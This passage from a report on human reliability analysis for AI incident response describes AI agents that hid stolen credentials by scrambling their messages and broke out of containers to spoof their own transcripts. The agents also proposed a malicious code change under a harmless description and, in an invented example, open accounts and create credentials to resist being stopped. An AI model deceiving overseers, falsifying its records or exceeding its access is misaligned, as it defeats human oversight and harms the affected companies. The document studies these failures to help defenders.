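Some of the most important evidence was in the logs but unreadable, because the agents had cut their messages into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. A simple search of the logs found only 25 per cent of the secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials) that Hugging Face recovered after working out the key. Replacing only those credentials could have undermined the containment, because the other three-quarters might still have worked, and the team could not have told from the search results that any were missing.

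An agent can also falsify its own record. Agents in OpenAI's test believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to change what the transcripts showed. Some broke out of the container where their commands ran and replaced part of the software that executed them. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused returned "SPOOFTEST" immediately.

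METR found clear signs of such spoofing in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined. All were small, obvious experiments. More skilful spoofing would have been harder to find, and METR's search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. But agents had to take visible steps to set up the spoof, so an investigator can look for the point where the transcript stops being trustworthy. A second record that the agent can't alter is better still. The invoice engineer can use the bank's ledger, which shows what the agent paid regardless of what its own log contains.

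Even accurate records had gaps. Container resets wiped the agent's most recent activity from the transcript. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how much activity was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

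Responders elsewhere could use the same check. The invoice engineer could pick 100 payments from the bank's ledger and look for each one in the agent's log. If she found them all, she could be about 95 per cent confident that the log was missing at most 3 per cent of payments.

### When the assistant refuses

Hugging Face's team could not practically read 17,600 actions by hand, so it first tried leading commercial AI models, which run on their providers' servers. The analysis required sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't name the models, but noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* both identify them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

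The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own machines, so the attack data, including the stolen credentials, never left the company. The team used the model to unscramble the agents' messages, decode their programs and build a tool for browsing the record. AI analysis also helped the team reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the agents had touched.

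Hugging Face estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days, but nobody did the same analysis by hand for comparison. The analysis gave a detailed account of what the intruder had done, but when Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion.

The argument for giving defenders unrestricted tools is that attackers already have them. Hugging Face believed at the time that its attacker was not bound by any usage policy. Meanwhile, the filters stopped the company from reading its own logs. Defenders have to work with malicious code because attackers leave it behind, and a refusal harms them most during an incident.

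The argument for restrictions is that the same abilities help both attackers and responders. A model that can explain how an exploit works can often help improve it, and an attacker can claim to be a responder as easily as a responder can. The same incident provides some evidence for restrictions. OpenAI had switched off the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, so that it could take the hacking test. METR didn't investigate what would have happened with the filters on, but thinks it likely that they would have blocked many of the agents' actions. Filters like those that hindered Hugging Face might therefore have prevented part of the attack.

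How much protection the restrictions provide depends partly on what attackers can get elsewhere. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, assessed GLM-5.2 the day before the attack began. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. Based on these findings, filters on the commercial models delay a determined attacker by perhaps a few months. That is enough time to fix a lot of software, but it is much less protection than denying attackers the ability altogether.

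AI developers can keep the filters for most people and lift them for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing are programmes of this kind. METR's experience shows that lifting the filters can work. Its investigators also ran into them at first, and OpenAI then gave them an unfiltered version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as crucial. But they were in OpenAI's offices at its invitation. A company that discovers on a Sunday that it needs an exemption is in a much weaker position, and a small company may not qualify for one.

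Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house before an incident, though it doesn't argue against safeguards on commercial models. This is sound advice for a company with the hardware. One reader of the disclosure asked what companies without it should do, and another replied that four desktop-sized machines would be enough, but neither reported a test. A cheaper first step is to feed the logs of an old attack to the assistant the company already uses and see whether it refuses.

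### What the investigators' assistants got wrong

METR and Redwood had six days to examine about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Tokens are the fragments of words that models process. A transcript of five million tokens contains about 3.75 million words, which would take one person 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other AI agents. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

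METR reports that one analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check samples, but they couldn't judge an excerpt without a lot of context, so they often had to rely on the AI's claims without verifying them.

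GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to review the episode, its analysis was worse. It said the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

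A more basic worry was that instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. They were only about 5 per cent of the agents involved, but METR couldn't rule out that the model would mislead investigators about the other agents. METR noticed no specific lie but wasn't confident that it would have caught one.

METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that no human team could have done the work in six days. On-call engineers face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy, with a shorter deadline. They can manage it partly by asking an AI assistant questions whose answers are easy to check, such as "Which credentials did the agent use, and on which lines of the log?" An engineer can open those lines to check the answer, but has no such quick check for "Was the agent trying to deceive anyone?" An assistant that reads logs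 should also be unable to change anything, because a log may contain a prompt injection.

### Trials and benchmarks

Controlled trials mostly show that assistants help. In 2024, the team behind the formaldehyde simulator also reported on 47 participants, some of whom had an AI system that estimated the state of the plant and recommended what to do next. Those who had it found the work less demanding and understood the situation better, which is promising for people facing many alarms at once. But people can feel less burdened without making fewer errors, and a trial in which the advice is usually good can't show what people do when it is bad.

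Trials in computer security have the same gap. In a 2025 study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 148 security analysts investigated two simulated alerts. Those with an AI assistant, supplied by the vendor Dropzone AI, finished 45 to 61 per cent faster and were 22 to 29 per cent more accurate. In 2024, researchers at Microsoft reported gains of around 30 per cent in both speed and accuracy for IT administrators who used its commercial product Security Copilot. Both studies involved the assistant's vendor, but the gains are large enough that some of them are probably real. But the tasks were well defined and had known answers, whereas OpenAI's responders on 27 June traced their alert to its source without much trouble and then had to decide what it meant.

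Benchmarks test the AI without a person. OpenRCA, published in 2025, tests whether a model can identify the causes of 335 failures in three large software systems from their monitoring data. The best model at the time solved about 11 per cent. ITBench, which IBM released the same year, tests whether models can resolve realistic faults, and the early agents resolved fewer than 15 per cent of those in its reliability section. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved roughly a third of OpenRCA, and several stronger models have come out since, so the early scores are a poor guide to how well the best current assistants perform.

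Even a current score wouldn't give an analyst a human error probability, because two assistants with the same benchmark score could have opposite effects on the people who use them. OpenRCA gives no credit for a partly correct answer, yet an assistant that names the right server but the wrong fault could save an engineer an hour. A wrong but convincing answer could waste an hour of her time.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

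Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automatic aid instead of checking other information. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated flight. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who didn't. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong advice, even though the instruments contradicted it.

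Experience makes people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but it doesn't remove the problem. Radiologists are used to disagreeing with each other about images, yet wrong suggestions still swayed them in one study. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

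People who respond to AI failures may be more easily misled by their tools than the radiologists, who could see the whole image. An engineer who reads an assistant's summary of 17,600 actions usually sees only what the summary includes. She could look at the rest, but she is using the assistant because she doesn't have time to read all the actions herself.

People can also lose skills they no longer practise. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work, leaves people with the rare and difficult cases, and removes the practice that would have prepared them. Some evidence comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors there did without AI, before and after the clinics introduced it. Within months, the share in which these experienced doctors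 found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the clinics had become busier, so lost skill may not explain the whole fall.

No comparable study exists for on-call engineers, who get little practice with serious incidents even without AI. A company can find out how much its staff depend on the AI assistant by running some drills without it. It needs to know this anyway, because the assistant may refuse to help or may run on the service that has failed.

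### Whether two imperfect reviewers miss only 6 per cent

Suppose a company's engineers miss 20 per cent of hazards and its AI misses 30 per cent. It is tempting to conclude that together they miss only 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 per cent. The correct calculation is:

chance that both miss = chance that the AI misses × chance that the person misses what the AI missed

As with the two stop paths, the answer is the product of the two chances only if the misses are independent, so that the person's chance of a miss is still 20 per cent even after the other miss. Human reliability analysts use the term dependence for cases where one failure makes the other more likely.

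The person and the AI can tend to miss the same hazards even if they never see each other's work, because some hazards are harder for everyone to spot. For example, 80 per cent of hazards might be obvious and 20 per cent might be subtle, such as an agent using a valid password for the wrong purpose.

| | Obvious hazards (80%) | Subtle hazards (20%) | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person misses | 5% | 80% | 20% |
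| AI misses | 15% | 90% | 30% |
| Both miss | 0.75% | 72% | 15% |

The person and the AI have the same overall miss rates as before, and within each column their misses are independent. Yet together they miss 15 per cent of hazards, two and a half times the 6 per cent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. The AI catches only a quarter of the hazards the person misses, whereas it would catch 70 per cent if their misses were independent overall. Nearly all the hazards both miss are subtle ones, which may be the most serious.

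If an engineer looks for hazards without knowing what the AI concluded, adding the AI can't cause more hazards to be missed, because the pair catches everything she would have caught alone. But if she first sees "no problems found" from the AI, she may look less carefully and become more likely to miss the hazards that the AI missed.

| Chance that the person misses what the AI missed | Both miss |
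|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 6% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 67% | 20%, the same as the person alone |
| 80% | 24%, worse than the person alone |

Nobody has measured these values for AI incidents, but a large rise is plausible. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid had missed, compared with 3 per cent for students without it.

The 6 per cent figure also holds only if the engineer accepts every correct warning. If the misses are independent, the engineer misses but the AI catches 14 per cent of all hazards. If she wrongly dismisses a quarter of the AI's warnings about these, another 3.5 per cent of all hazards get through, for a total of 9.5 per cent. She has reason to dismiss some warnings, because a company that acts whenever either reviewer objects gets the false alarms of both. If each independently objects to 10 per cent of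 harmless events, at least one of them objects to 19 per cent.

Having the engineer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's would reduce automation bias but take some time. It does not help with subtle hazards. To catch those, the AI needs to work from different evidence than the engineer, such as the bank's ledger when she is reading the agent's log. A second copy of the same model is likely to add much less, as METR's investigators found with the malicious code change.

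A company can measure the joint miss rate directly by planting known hazards in its drills and counting how many get past both the engineer and the AI. About 70 planted hazards would give it an 80 per cent chance of telling a joint miss rate of 15 per cent from one of 6 per cent. The engineer should work with the AI in the drill as she would at night. The planted hazards should include the kind that have fooled people before, because using only obvious ones will give far too low an estimate of the miss rate.

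## Methods for estimating an error probability

A company that plants hazards in its drills can measure its own error rates, but it needs dozens of trials for each task. Until it has them, an analyst has to take an error rate from other work and adjust it. Engineers and psychologists have been developing methods for this since the 1960s, and these can give very different estimates for the same task.

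In an invented example, a software company has 200 agents fixing bugs in a test copy of its product. At 15:00 the on-call responder gets an alert about odd traffic to a package server that several teams share. Without being told to, the agents have been leaving each other messages there and have opened an administrator account. At 15:40 the server will send the day's update to customers, and the agents could use the account to alter the update. The responder has to recognise that the agents are acting outside their task and then stop them by following an eight-step written procedure.

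Diagnosis and execution fail in different ways, so the analyst estimates them separately. The procedure takes about ten minutes, including a small margin, which leaves 30 minutes for diagnosis. The diagnosis succeeds only if, by 15:30, the responder has recognised what the agents are doing and decided to stop them.

### THERP

Alan Swain began developing the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, in the early 1960s. He and Henry Guttmann published the full handbook for the NRC in 1983. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and looks up an error rate for each. She then adjusts the rates for stress and skill and combines them, allowing for dependence between steps. The method suits the eight-step procedure well.

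Diagnosis is harder to divide into steps, so Swain and Guttmann instead tabulated the probability that a control room crew still hasn't diagnosed an abnormal event after a given number of minutes.

| Time available | Screening table | Nominal table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
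| About a day | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

The screening figures are deliberately pessimistic. An analyst uses them for a first pass, drops the tasks that hardly matter even at those rates, and studies the rest more carefully.

For the 30 minutes in the example, the tables give 0.01 or 0.001. Both are probably much too low here, because they describe several trained people in a room built for the purpose, while the company has one person with a laptop and an ambiguous alert. The tables also allow little adjustment for how confusing an event is. The later methods address this by starting from a base rate and adjusting it for the conditions.

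### SPAR-H

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory released the first version of SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) in 1995 as a quicker alternative to THERP. The method has only two base rates, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking involved, including the decision to act. The analyst multiplies these rates by eight performance shaping factors.

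The 2005 manual by David Gertman and colleagues gives these multipliers for diagnosis when a reactor is running:

| Factor | Multipliers, from worst to best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | certain failure, 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 1 |
| Stress | 5, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Complexity | 5, 2, 1, 0.1 | 5 |
| Experience and training | 10, 1, 0.5 | 1 |
| Procedures | 50, 20, 5, 1, 0.5 | 5 |
| Displays and controls | 50, 10, 1, 0.5 | 1 |
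| Fitness for duty | certain failure, 5, 1 | 1 |
| Work processes | 2, 1, 0.8 | 1 |

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to choose the levels. Unexpected alarms and a threat of serious financial loss point to high stress, so the analyst enters 2. Complexity is high (5) because the evidence is ambiguous and the responder has to consider several explanations at once. The company has a diagnostic guide for this kind of event, but its instructions are hard to follow, so it is rated "available, but poor" (5). Available time is nominal because an average responder would finish within 30 minutes, with only a little to spare. The multipliers give a product of 50, and 50 × 0.01 is 0.5.

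That is still a possible probability, but it soon stops being one. If the responder's screens were poor as well, the analyst would multiply by another 10 and get 5, which would mean that the responder fails five times out of one. SPAR-H therefore has a correction, in which F is the product of the multipliers:

corrected probability = base × F ÷ (base × (F − 1) + 1)

In the example, the error probability is 0.5 ÷ (0.01 × 49 + 1), or about 0.34. With poor screens as well, it is 0.83.

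The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. A base rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 50 gives 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or about 0.34. Odds can grow without limit, so the analyst can keep adding bad conditions and the probability will stay below 1.

Analysts have had conflicting instructions about when to apply the correction. The 2005 manual requires it whenever three or more factors are adverse, as they are here. Whaley and colleagues (2011) limit it to results above 1, which would leave the example at 0.5. Under either rule, worse conditions can lower the estimated error probability. High complexity (5) and an incomplete diagnostic guide (20) give 5 × 20 × 0.01, or 1, under the 2005 rule. Adding high stress makes three adverse factors, which triggers the correction and lowers the estimate to 0.67.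 Under the 2011 rule, high stress, moderate complexity and an incomplete guide give 0.80, but raising complexity to "high" lowers the estimate to 0.67. Analysts can avoid this problem by applying the correction every time, which barely changes small estimates (0.05 becomes 0.048). The SPAR-H figures from here on do that.

The choice of levels affects the estimate more than the correction does. Whaley and colleagues admit that analysts can find it difficult to tell an incomplete procedure from a poor one. If this analyst decides that the guide is incomplete, the estimate doubles from 0.34 to 0.67. She could also enter 10 for low experience, because nobody at the company has seen agents cooperate like this, which gives 0.83. But she has probably rated complexity as high partly because the situation is unfamiliar, so she would be counting one difficulty twice. The guidance repeatedly warns against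 this, and tells analysts to leave a factor at 1 unless they have enough information to judge it and it drives performance.

An analyst who makes the opposite mistake and gives all eight factors their best rating gets a diagnosis error rate of one in a million. Whaley and colleagues note that a man in his forties has about that chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour, so a figure that small leaves out failures at least as likely as the ones it counts. They suggest a floor of 0.00001 for any single estimate. They expect most estimates for responses to an accident to lie between 0.0001 and 0.1, so 0.34 would be unusually high for a nuclear crew, though it seems less surprising for one person with a bad guide facing 200 agents.

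### Where the SPAR-H numbers come from

The manual doesn't clearly explain where the multipliers came from. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007), written later by two of the method's developers, traces the diagnosis base rate to the 30-minute row of THERP's screening table. If the developers had used the nominal table, the base rate would have been 0.001, and the estimate for the example would be about 0.05 instead of 0.34. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a choice of table that has nothing to do with agents.

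Most of the original multipliers also came from THERP. Experts judged which THERP item best matched each SPAR-H level, and some matches were loose. In 1995 the developers multiplied the error rate by 10 when a procedure was absent, although the THERP item they listed for this only doubles it. The 2005 manual uses a multiplier of 50. The developers found no THERP figure for poor teamwork, so they reasoned that a crew that communicates badly is about as badly off as one without training or procedures, and used 10 again. The multipliers below 1, which apply to good conditions, came from expert judgement with no direct link to data. Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the factors may overlap and that their effects may not multiply.

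The numbers are still reasonable guesses by people who knew control rooms well, and an analyst can use them to compare remedies. In the example, rewriting the guide so that it no longer hinders diagnosis would cut the estimate from 0.34 to 0.09. Removing the stress would cut it only to 0.20, and rewriting a guide is much easier for the company than calming somebody down. This ranking depends on the ratio between the multipliers for procedures and stress, so a fairly large error in the base rate would not change it.

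### HEART

The British ergonomist J. C. Williams published the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, in 1986. The analyst first matches the task to one from a short list of generic tasks, each with its own error probability. The probability is 0.0004 for a completely familiar routine task, 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, and 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed.

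She then looks through 38 error-producing conditions, each with the largest effect that Williams thought it could have. Being new to a situation can multiply the error rate by up to 17, and a shortage of time to detect and correct errors by up to 11. For each condition that applies, she judges what proportion of the full effect is present:

error probability = generic rate × ((maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1), with one such bracket for each condition

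Suppose a second analyst applies HEART to the same diagnosis. He chooses the complex task (0.16). He thinks that a responder who starts with the wrong explanation would have little chance to find a better one in 30 minutes, so he includes the time shortage at 40 per cent of its full effect:

0.16 × ((11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1) = 0.16 × 5 = 0.80

One method gives the responder about a one in three chance of failing, and the other gives four in five. Much of the gap comes from the analysts' choices about which factors to include. The first estimate includes stress and a poor guide but assumes there is enough time. The second assumes time is short but leaves out stress and the guide. Both assumptions about time are defensible, because 30 minutes can be enough for an average diagnosis but too short to recover from a false start.

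HEART has conditions for stress, which multiplies the error probability by up to 1.3, and for poor information in procedures, which multiplies it by up to 3. The analysts can therefore compare HEART with SPAR-H on the same factors. In this comparison, every HEART condition applies at 40 per cent of its full effect, and a time shortage in SPAR-H means "barely adequate" time, which has a multiplier of 10.

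| Conditions counted | SPAR-H | HEART |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Complexity, stress and poor procedures | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Complexity and time shortage | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| All four | 0.83 | 1 (1.61 before capping) |

When both analysts count complexity, stress and procedures, their estimates almost agree, but this is partly luck. HEART's starting value is more than three times as high, but its adjustments for stress and procedures are much smaller. If the second analyst applied the procedures condition at its full effect instead of 40 per cent, his estimate would be 0.54.

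The proportion is the weakest part of HEART, because the method does not tie a figure such as "40 per cent" to any observation. A proportion of 10 per cent for the time shortage gives an error probability of 0.32, and any proportion above 52.5 per cent gives a result above 1. HEART has no correction like SPAR-H's, so analysts cap the result at 1.

Each generic task also covers a wide range of work. "Complex task" could mean flying an aircraft through a storm or finding a fault in a refinery, and 0.16 can't be right for every such task. SPAR-H applies a single base rate to an even wider range. Neither analyst has made an arithmetic mistake, and no general argument shows which number is closer to the truth.

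Some decisions would be the same whether the error probability is 0.34 or 0.80. In either case, the company would be unwise to let a customer update depend on one person's diagnosis. It could instead make the server hold any update that an unapproved account has touched. The difference would matter if the company were deciding whether to spend $50,000 on a project to improve diagnosis, because the project could prevent more than twice as many failures at 0.80 as at 0.34.

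### How the methods count stress

The stress experiments described earlier show an analyst which way to adjust an error probability, but the methods differ on how much to adjust it. THERP separates step-by-step work from dynamic tasks, in which a person has to keep track of several things and decide what to do next.

| Method and task | Heavy workload or high stress | Threat or extreme stress |
|---|---|---|
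| THERP, step-by-step, skilled person | × 2 | × 5 |
| THERP, step-by-step, novice | × 4 | × 10 |
| THERP, dynamic task, skilled person | × 5 | error probability of 0.25 |
| THERP, dynamic task, novice | × 10 | error probability of 0.50 |
| SPAR-H | × 2 | × 5 |
| HEART | up to × 1.3 | no separate level |

In two cells, Swain and Guttmann used fixed probabilities instead of multipliers. They judged that a skilled person whose life or career seems to be at risk will get a diagnosis or another dynamic task wrong about a quarter of the time, whatever the usual rate. In the example, 0.25 would replace 0.01 or 0.001. So THERP can give a figure near SPAR-H's, but only if the analyst decides that the responder feels threatened and not merely busy.

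High and extreme stress are hard to tell apart in advance. In SPAR-H, extreme stress makes most people's performance deteriorate drastically, and may involve a threat to someone's safety, self-esteem or professional status. Most responders won't be in physical danger, but one who thinks she will lose her job if she stops 200 agents needlessly could fit this description. Changing "high" to "extreme" raises the SPAR-H estimate for the example from 0.34 to 0.56. A company can reduce responders' fear of losing their jobs by promising not to punish needless stops.

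The upside-down U also appears in these methods. THERP doubles the error rate when stress is very low, to allow for people who have too little to do. SPAR-H treats a little stress as nominal and does not lower the error rate for it. SPAR-H's approach seems safer, given how weak the evidence for the curve is.

An analyst can easily count time pressure twice. Whaley and colleagues classify the feeling of being rushed as stress, and the actual minutes as available time. If the analyst has already raised the estimate because there are too few minutes, she should add little or nothing for the stress caused by that shortage.

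SPAR-H and HEART use very different multipliers for fatigue. SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis error rate by 5 for degraded fitness, while HEART multiplies it by at most 1.1 for disrupted sleep. In Landrigan's hospital study, long shifts were associated with 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors, but only 1.4 times as many serious errors of all kinds. This gives some support for a large multiplier for diagnosis and a small one for routine work. It is only one study, but its figures are closer to measurements than either method's multiplier.

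### CREAM and ATHEANA

Erik Hollnagel objected to starting from a fixed error rate and treating the circumstances as an adjustment. In his Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, CREAM (1998), the circumstances determine how much control people have over what they do next. He described four control modes:

- In scrambled control, people choose their next action almost at random. The error probability is between 0.1 and 1.
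- In opportunistic control, they respond to whatever stands out, with a probability of 0.01 to 0.5.
- In tactical control, they follow a known procedure or rule, with a probability of 0.001 to 0.1.
- In strategic control, they have time to look ahead and plan, with a probability of 0.000005 to 0.01.

To find the mode, the analyst rates nine conditions, including training, procedures, time of day and the number of goals a person has to pursue at once. She counts how many would improve performance and how many would reduce it, then looks up the mode on a chart. In the example, poor instructions, weak support from the screens and too many simultaneous goals, with nothing to offset them, would point to opportunistic control. The range of error probabilities for that mode includes SPAR-H's 0.34 but also 0.02, so it is nearly useless as an estimate. Hollnagel's term is still a rather good description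 of a responder who jumps between messages, server accounts and calls from other teams.

CREAM also has a more detailed version with base rates for particular errors. Its rate for a faulty diagnosis is 0.2, 20 times SPAR-H's base rate.

The NRC developed A Technique for Human Event Analysis, or ATHEANA, in the 1990s, after reviews of serious accidents had shown that operators often had good reasons for what they did. The analyst looks for error-forcing contexts, which are combinations of events and working conditions that make a wrong action likely. She starts with the expected course of an incident and asks how a real one might deviate from it in ways that would mislead a competent person. People who know the work then estimate the probabilities:

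chance of error = sum, over the contexts, of (chance of the context × chance of error in that context)

OpenAI's port-sweep alert in June suggests an obvious context to look for. The company in the example also runs hacking tests, and an alert that arrives during one looks like part of the test. Suppose that a test is running a quarter of the time. Its engineers think that 8 responders in 10 would then dismiss the alert, compared with 1 in 10 at other times:

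0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275

With these invented inputs, nearly three-quarters of the failures happen while a test is running, which is a quarter of the time. If the company labels its test traffic so that responders can recognize it, the estimate falls towards 0.1. The analyst would not have found this fix with SPAR-H or HEART, because "high complexity" doesn't specify what makes the situation confusing.

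This method is labor-intensive and relies on opinion. A team of specialists can spend weeks searching for contexts and may still not think of the one that matters. In early June, few people at OpenAI would have listed "agents use the package server as a message board" as a possible context, although one of its teams had already seen it happen.

### IDHEAS-ECA

The NRC staff published the current version of IDHEAS-ECA in 2022 because analysts had begun to need estimates for work that older methods didn't cover, such as setting up portable equipment outside the control room. The agency has been considering a switch from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA for some of its risk assessments.

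NRC divides a response into five functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and coordination between teams. Each can fail, and the response fails if any of them does. If the separate chances of failure are P₁ to P₅, the chance of getting the response wrong, P_c, is

P_c = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)(1 − P₄)(1 − P₅)

Twenty factors affect these chances. Three of them (how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is) set a base probability for each function. The other 17 include staffing, training, interruptions, fatigue and stress, and each has a weight, w. The weights combine by addition:

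chance that a function fails = base × (1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …)

A further term allows for recovery, but it has no effect unless the analyst can justify a value for it.

Three conditions with weights of 2, 5 and 5 raise the error rate tenfold in this formula, which adds their effects, and fiftyfold in SPAR-H, which multiplies them. The NRC staff chose addition largely because it fitted the experiments they had reviewed better. The agency also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for this part of the method. Counting the same difficulty under two headings distorts the estimate less with addition, which seems a real advantage because analysts often do this.

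For the diagnosis in the example, suppose the analyst estimates error probabilities of 0.02 for detection, 0.20 for understanding and 0.05 for the decision. These values are invented, not taken from the NRC's tables. P_c is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.26. Most of the risk is in understanding, so a louder alert would barely reduce P_c.

The method then accounts for P_t, the chance of being too late. If diagnosis takes as long as stopping the invoice agent did in the earlier example (a median of 20 minutes, with a sigma of 0.8), P_t is again 0.31 for a 30-minute limit. The overall chance of failure is then 1 − 0.74 × 0.69, or about 0.49.

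The SPAR-H estimate does not account for this variation in response times. The analyst rated the available time as nominal, with a multiplier of 1, because an average diagnosis fits into 30 minutes. But if response times vary this much, nearly a third of diagnoses will come too late. The true error probability may therefore be well above 0.34, even if all the other ratings are right. An analyst who uses SPAR-H for AI incidents should also calculate P_t, at least to check the "nominal" rating.

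Coordination between teams deserves more attention in AI incidents than it gets in SPAR-H. SPAR-H includes it under "work processes", which can at most double the diagnosis error rate. OpenAI's leaders misjudged the July outage mainly because they lacked information that two other teams had. The newer IDHEAS-ECA at least lists this kind of failure separately.

### When the AI is the thing that fails

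All of these methods assume that a machine's designers can largely describe how it fails. Most proposals for bringing AI into human reliability analysis keep that assumption and treat the AI as the operator's helper. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss systems that advise a control room operator or take over some of the operator's tasks. They think an analyst could account for a bad assistant under displays and controls, complexity, or training, or under teamwork if people come to treat the AI more like a colleague than like software. They add that the existing multipliers were not chosen with such systems in mind, and they would prefer new task types and factors.

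They worry most that operators will rely more and more on the assistant, until they are in charge only in name. An analyst who visits once and rates the training as nominal would miss this. The AI may also change after the analysis, which would make the estimate out of date.

Skogstad and colleagues think analysing a past event is much simpler, since the analyst already knows the outcome and how all the systems behaved. The Hugging Face case is a counterexample, because METR's investigators had to revise their explanation more than once and couldn't trust every transcript.

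Work on vehicles comes closer to the responder's problem. In 2020 Marilia Ramos and colleagues published a method for autonomous ships that diagrams the tasks of the ship's software and of the people on shore side by side. This shows the analyst where a software failure creates a task for a person, and whether that person would have the information and time to do it. The company could draw the same kind of diagram for its agents and its on-call staff. Unlike a ship that has lost its way, however, an agent might open new accounts when someone tries to stop it.

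Several features of AI incidents fit the existing factors fairly well. Speed fits under available time or P_t, and novelty fits under scenario familiarity in IDHEAS-ECA, low experience in SPAR-H (×10), or unfamiliar situations in HEART (up to ×17). These values are less certain than they look because they describe crews facing a rare fault in a plant they know thoroughly.

SPAR-H can also account for opacity. If the responder can't see why the agents are acting as they are, the analyst can rate the information as incomplete. If the agents' logs are false, the analyst can use the level for missing or misleading instruments, which has a multiplier of 50 and would raise the estimate in the example from 0.34 to 0.96. But a broken gauge is usually wrong in the same way every time, or at random. An agent might alter its log only when it does something forbidden, so the log would look reliable in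 every routine check.

A multiplier on the responder's error rate doesn't fit a system that reacts to the response. Suppose that the responder in the example has diagnosed the problem and has to revoke six credentials, at one a minute. If nothing else changes, she finishes in six minutes. If the agents create a new credential every two minutes, the total falls by only one every two minutes, and she needs about twelve minutes, which is more than the ten she has. If the agents replace each credential as soon as they lose it, she never finishes. In the last two cases she fails even though she diagnosed the problem and carried out every step correctly, so a higher error rate can't describe what went wrong.

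A reactor also changes while operators work on it, but engineers can calculate most of those changes beforehand and write the procedure to account for them. With the agents, the order of the steps may decide the outcome. If the responder first closes the account that the agents use to create credentials, six minutes is enough again. An analyst who takes the procedure as given and estimates only the chance of a slip would not notice that the order matters.

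Skogstad and colleagues suggest dynamic methods as a possible alternative to the traditional ones. In a dynamic analysis, a computer simulates people and equipment together over time, so that each action changes the situation for the next. This could represent agents that respond to being stopped, but somebody would have to specify their responses, which nobody can derive from physical laws. The company could get some evidence by running its stop procedure against test agents in a sealed copy of its systems and timing how long it takes until no credential works. It would use those times to estimate P_t. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, because the new one may respond differently.

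## Errors in multi-step procedures

In the example of the 200 bug-fixing agents, a responder who has diagnosed the problem by 15:30 has ten minutes to stop the agents before the server sends out its update. She follows the company's eight-step procedure:

1. Save a copy of the server's logs and list of accounts.
2. Close the administrator account that the agents opened.
3. Revoke the six credentials that the agents hold.
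4. Block the agents' network route to the server.
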